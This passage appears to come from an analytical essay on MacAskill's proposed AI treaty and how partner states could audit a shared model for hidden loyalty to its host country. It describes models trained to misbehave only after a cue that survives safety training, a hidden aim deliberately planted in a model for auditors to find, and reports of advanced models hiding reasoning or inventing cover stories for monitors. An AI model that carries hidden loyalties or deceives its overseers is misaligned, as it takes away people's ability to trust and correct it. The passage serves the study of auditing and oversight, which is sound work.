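MacAskill's draft treaty is meant to prevent deliberate bias through the "model spec", a document describing how the model should behave. Members would set limits on the spec by a two-thirds vote. His example is a rule that the model must not be loyal to any single country or person. Because a two-thirds vote could also remove this rule, the partners would want it in the treaty itself, with unanimity required to change it. The rule would also need to define loyalty, since a model that refuses to help anyone break American law could be behaving responsibly or giving the United States an advantage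 over its partners.

MacAskill does not explain how members would check that a model followed the rule. They could read the spec and the training data, and give the model pairs of tasks that differ only in which country is asking. Such tests should reveal a strong, consistent bias, but would be much less likely to find one that appears only in rare circumstances. If a hidden loyalty affected one task in 100,000, a random set of 10,000 tests would have less than a 10 percent chance of including one such task. Researchers have trained models to misbehave only after a particular cue, and found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behavior.

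Access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors find hidden aims. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams had this access, and all three found an aim that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. The fourth team could only ask the model questions, and it failed. Eight partners with access only to outputs would be in the fourth team's position. Even full access may not be enough with newer models, because the sources in the first Axios report said the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

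The first model would be the hardest to trust, since the host would have trained it before any partner could watch. The authority could have a mixed team repeat the later stages of training from an early checkpoint, though this would not remove a bias already present in that checkpoint. It could also have an unrelated model, built in another member country, review the first model's code and advice. Two models from different builders are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, but the reviewer might miss a flaw that a stronger model had hidden. Until members had better tests, they would be wise to keep the first model away from decisions in which the host's interests differ from theirs, including how to train its successor.
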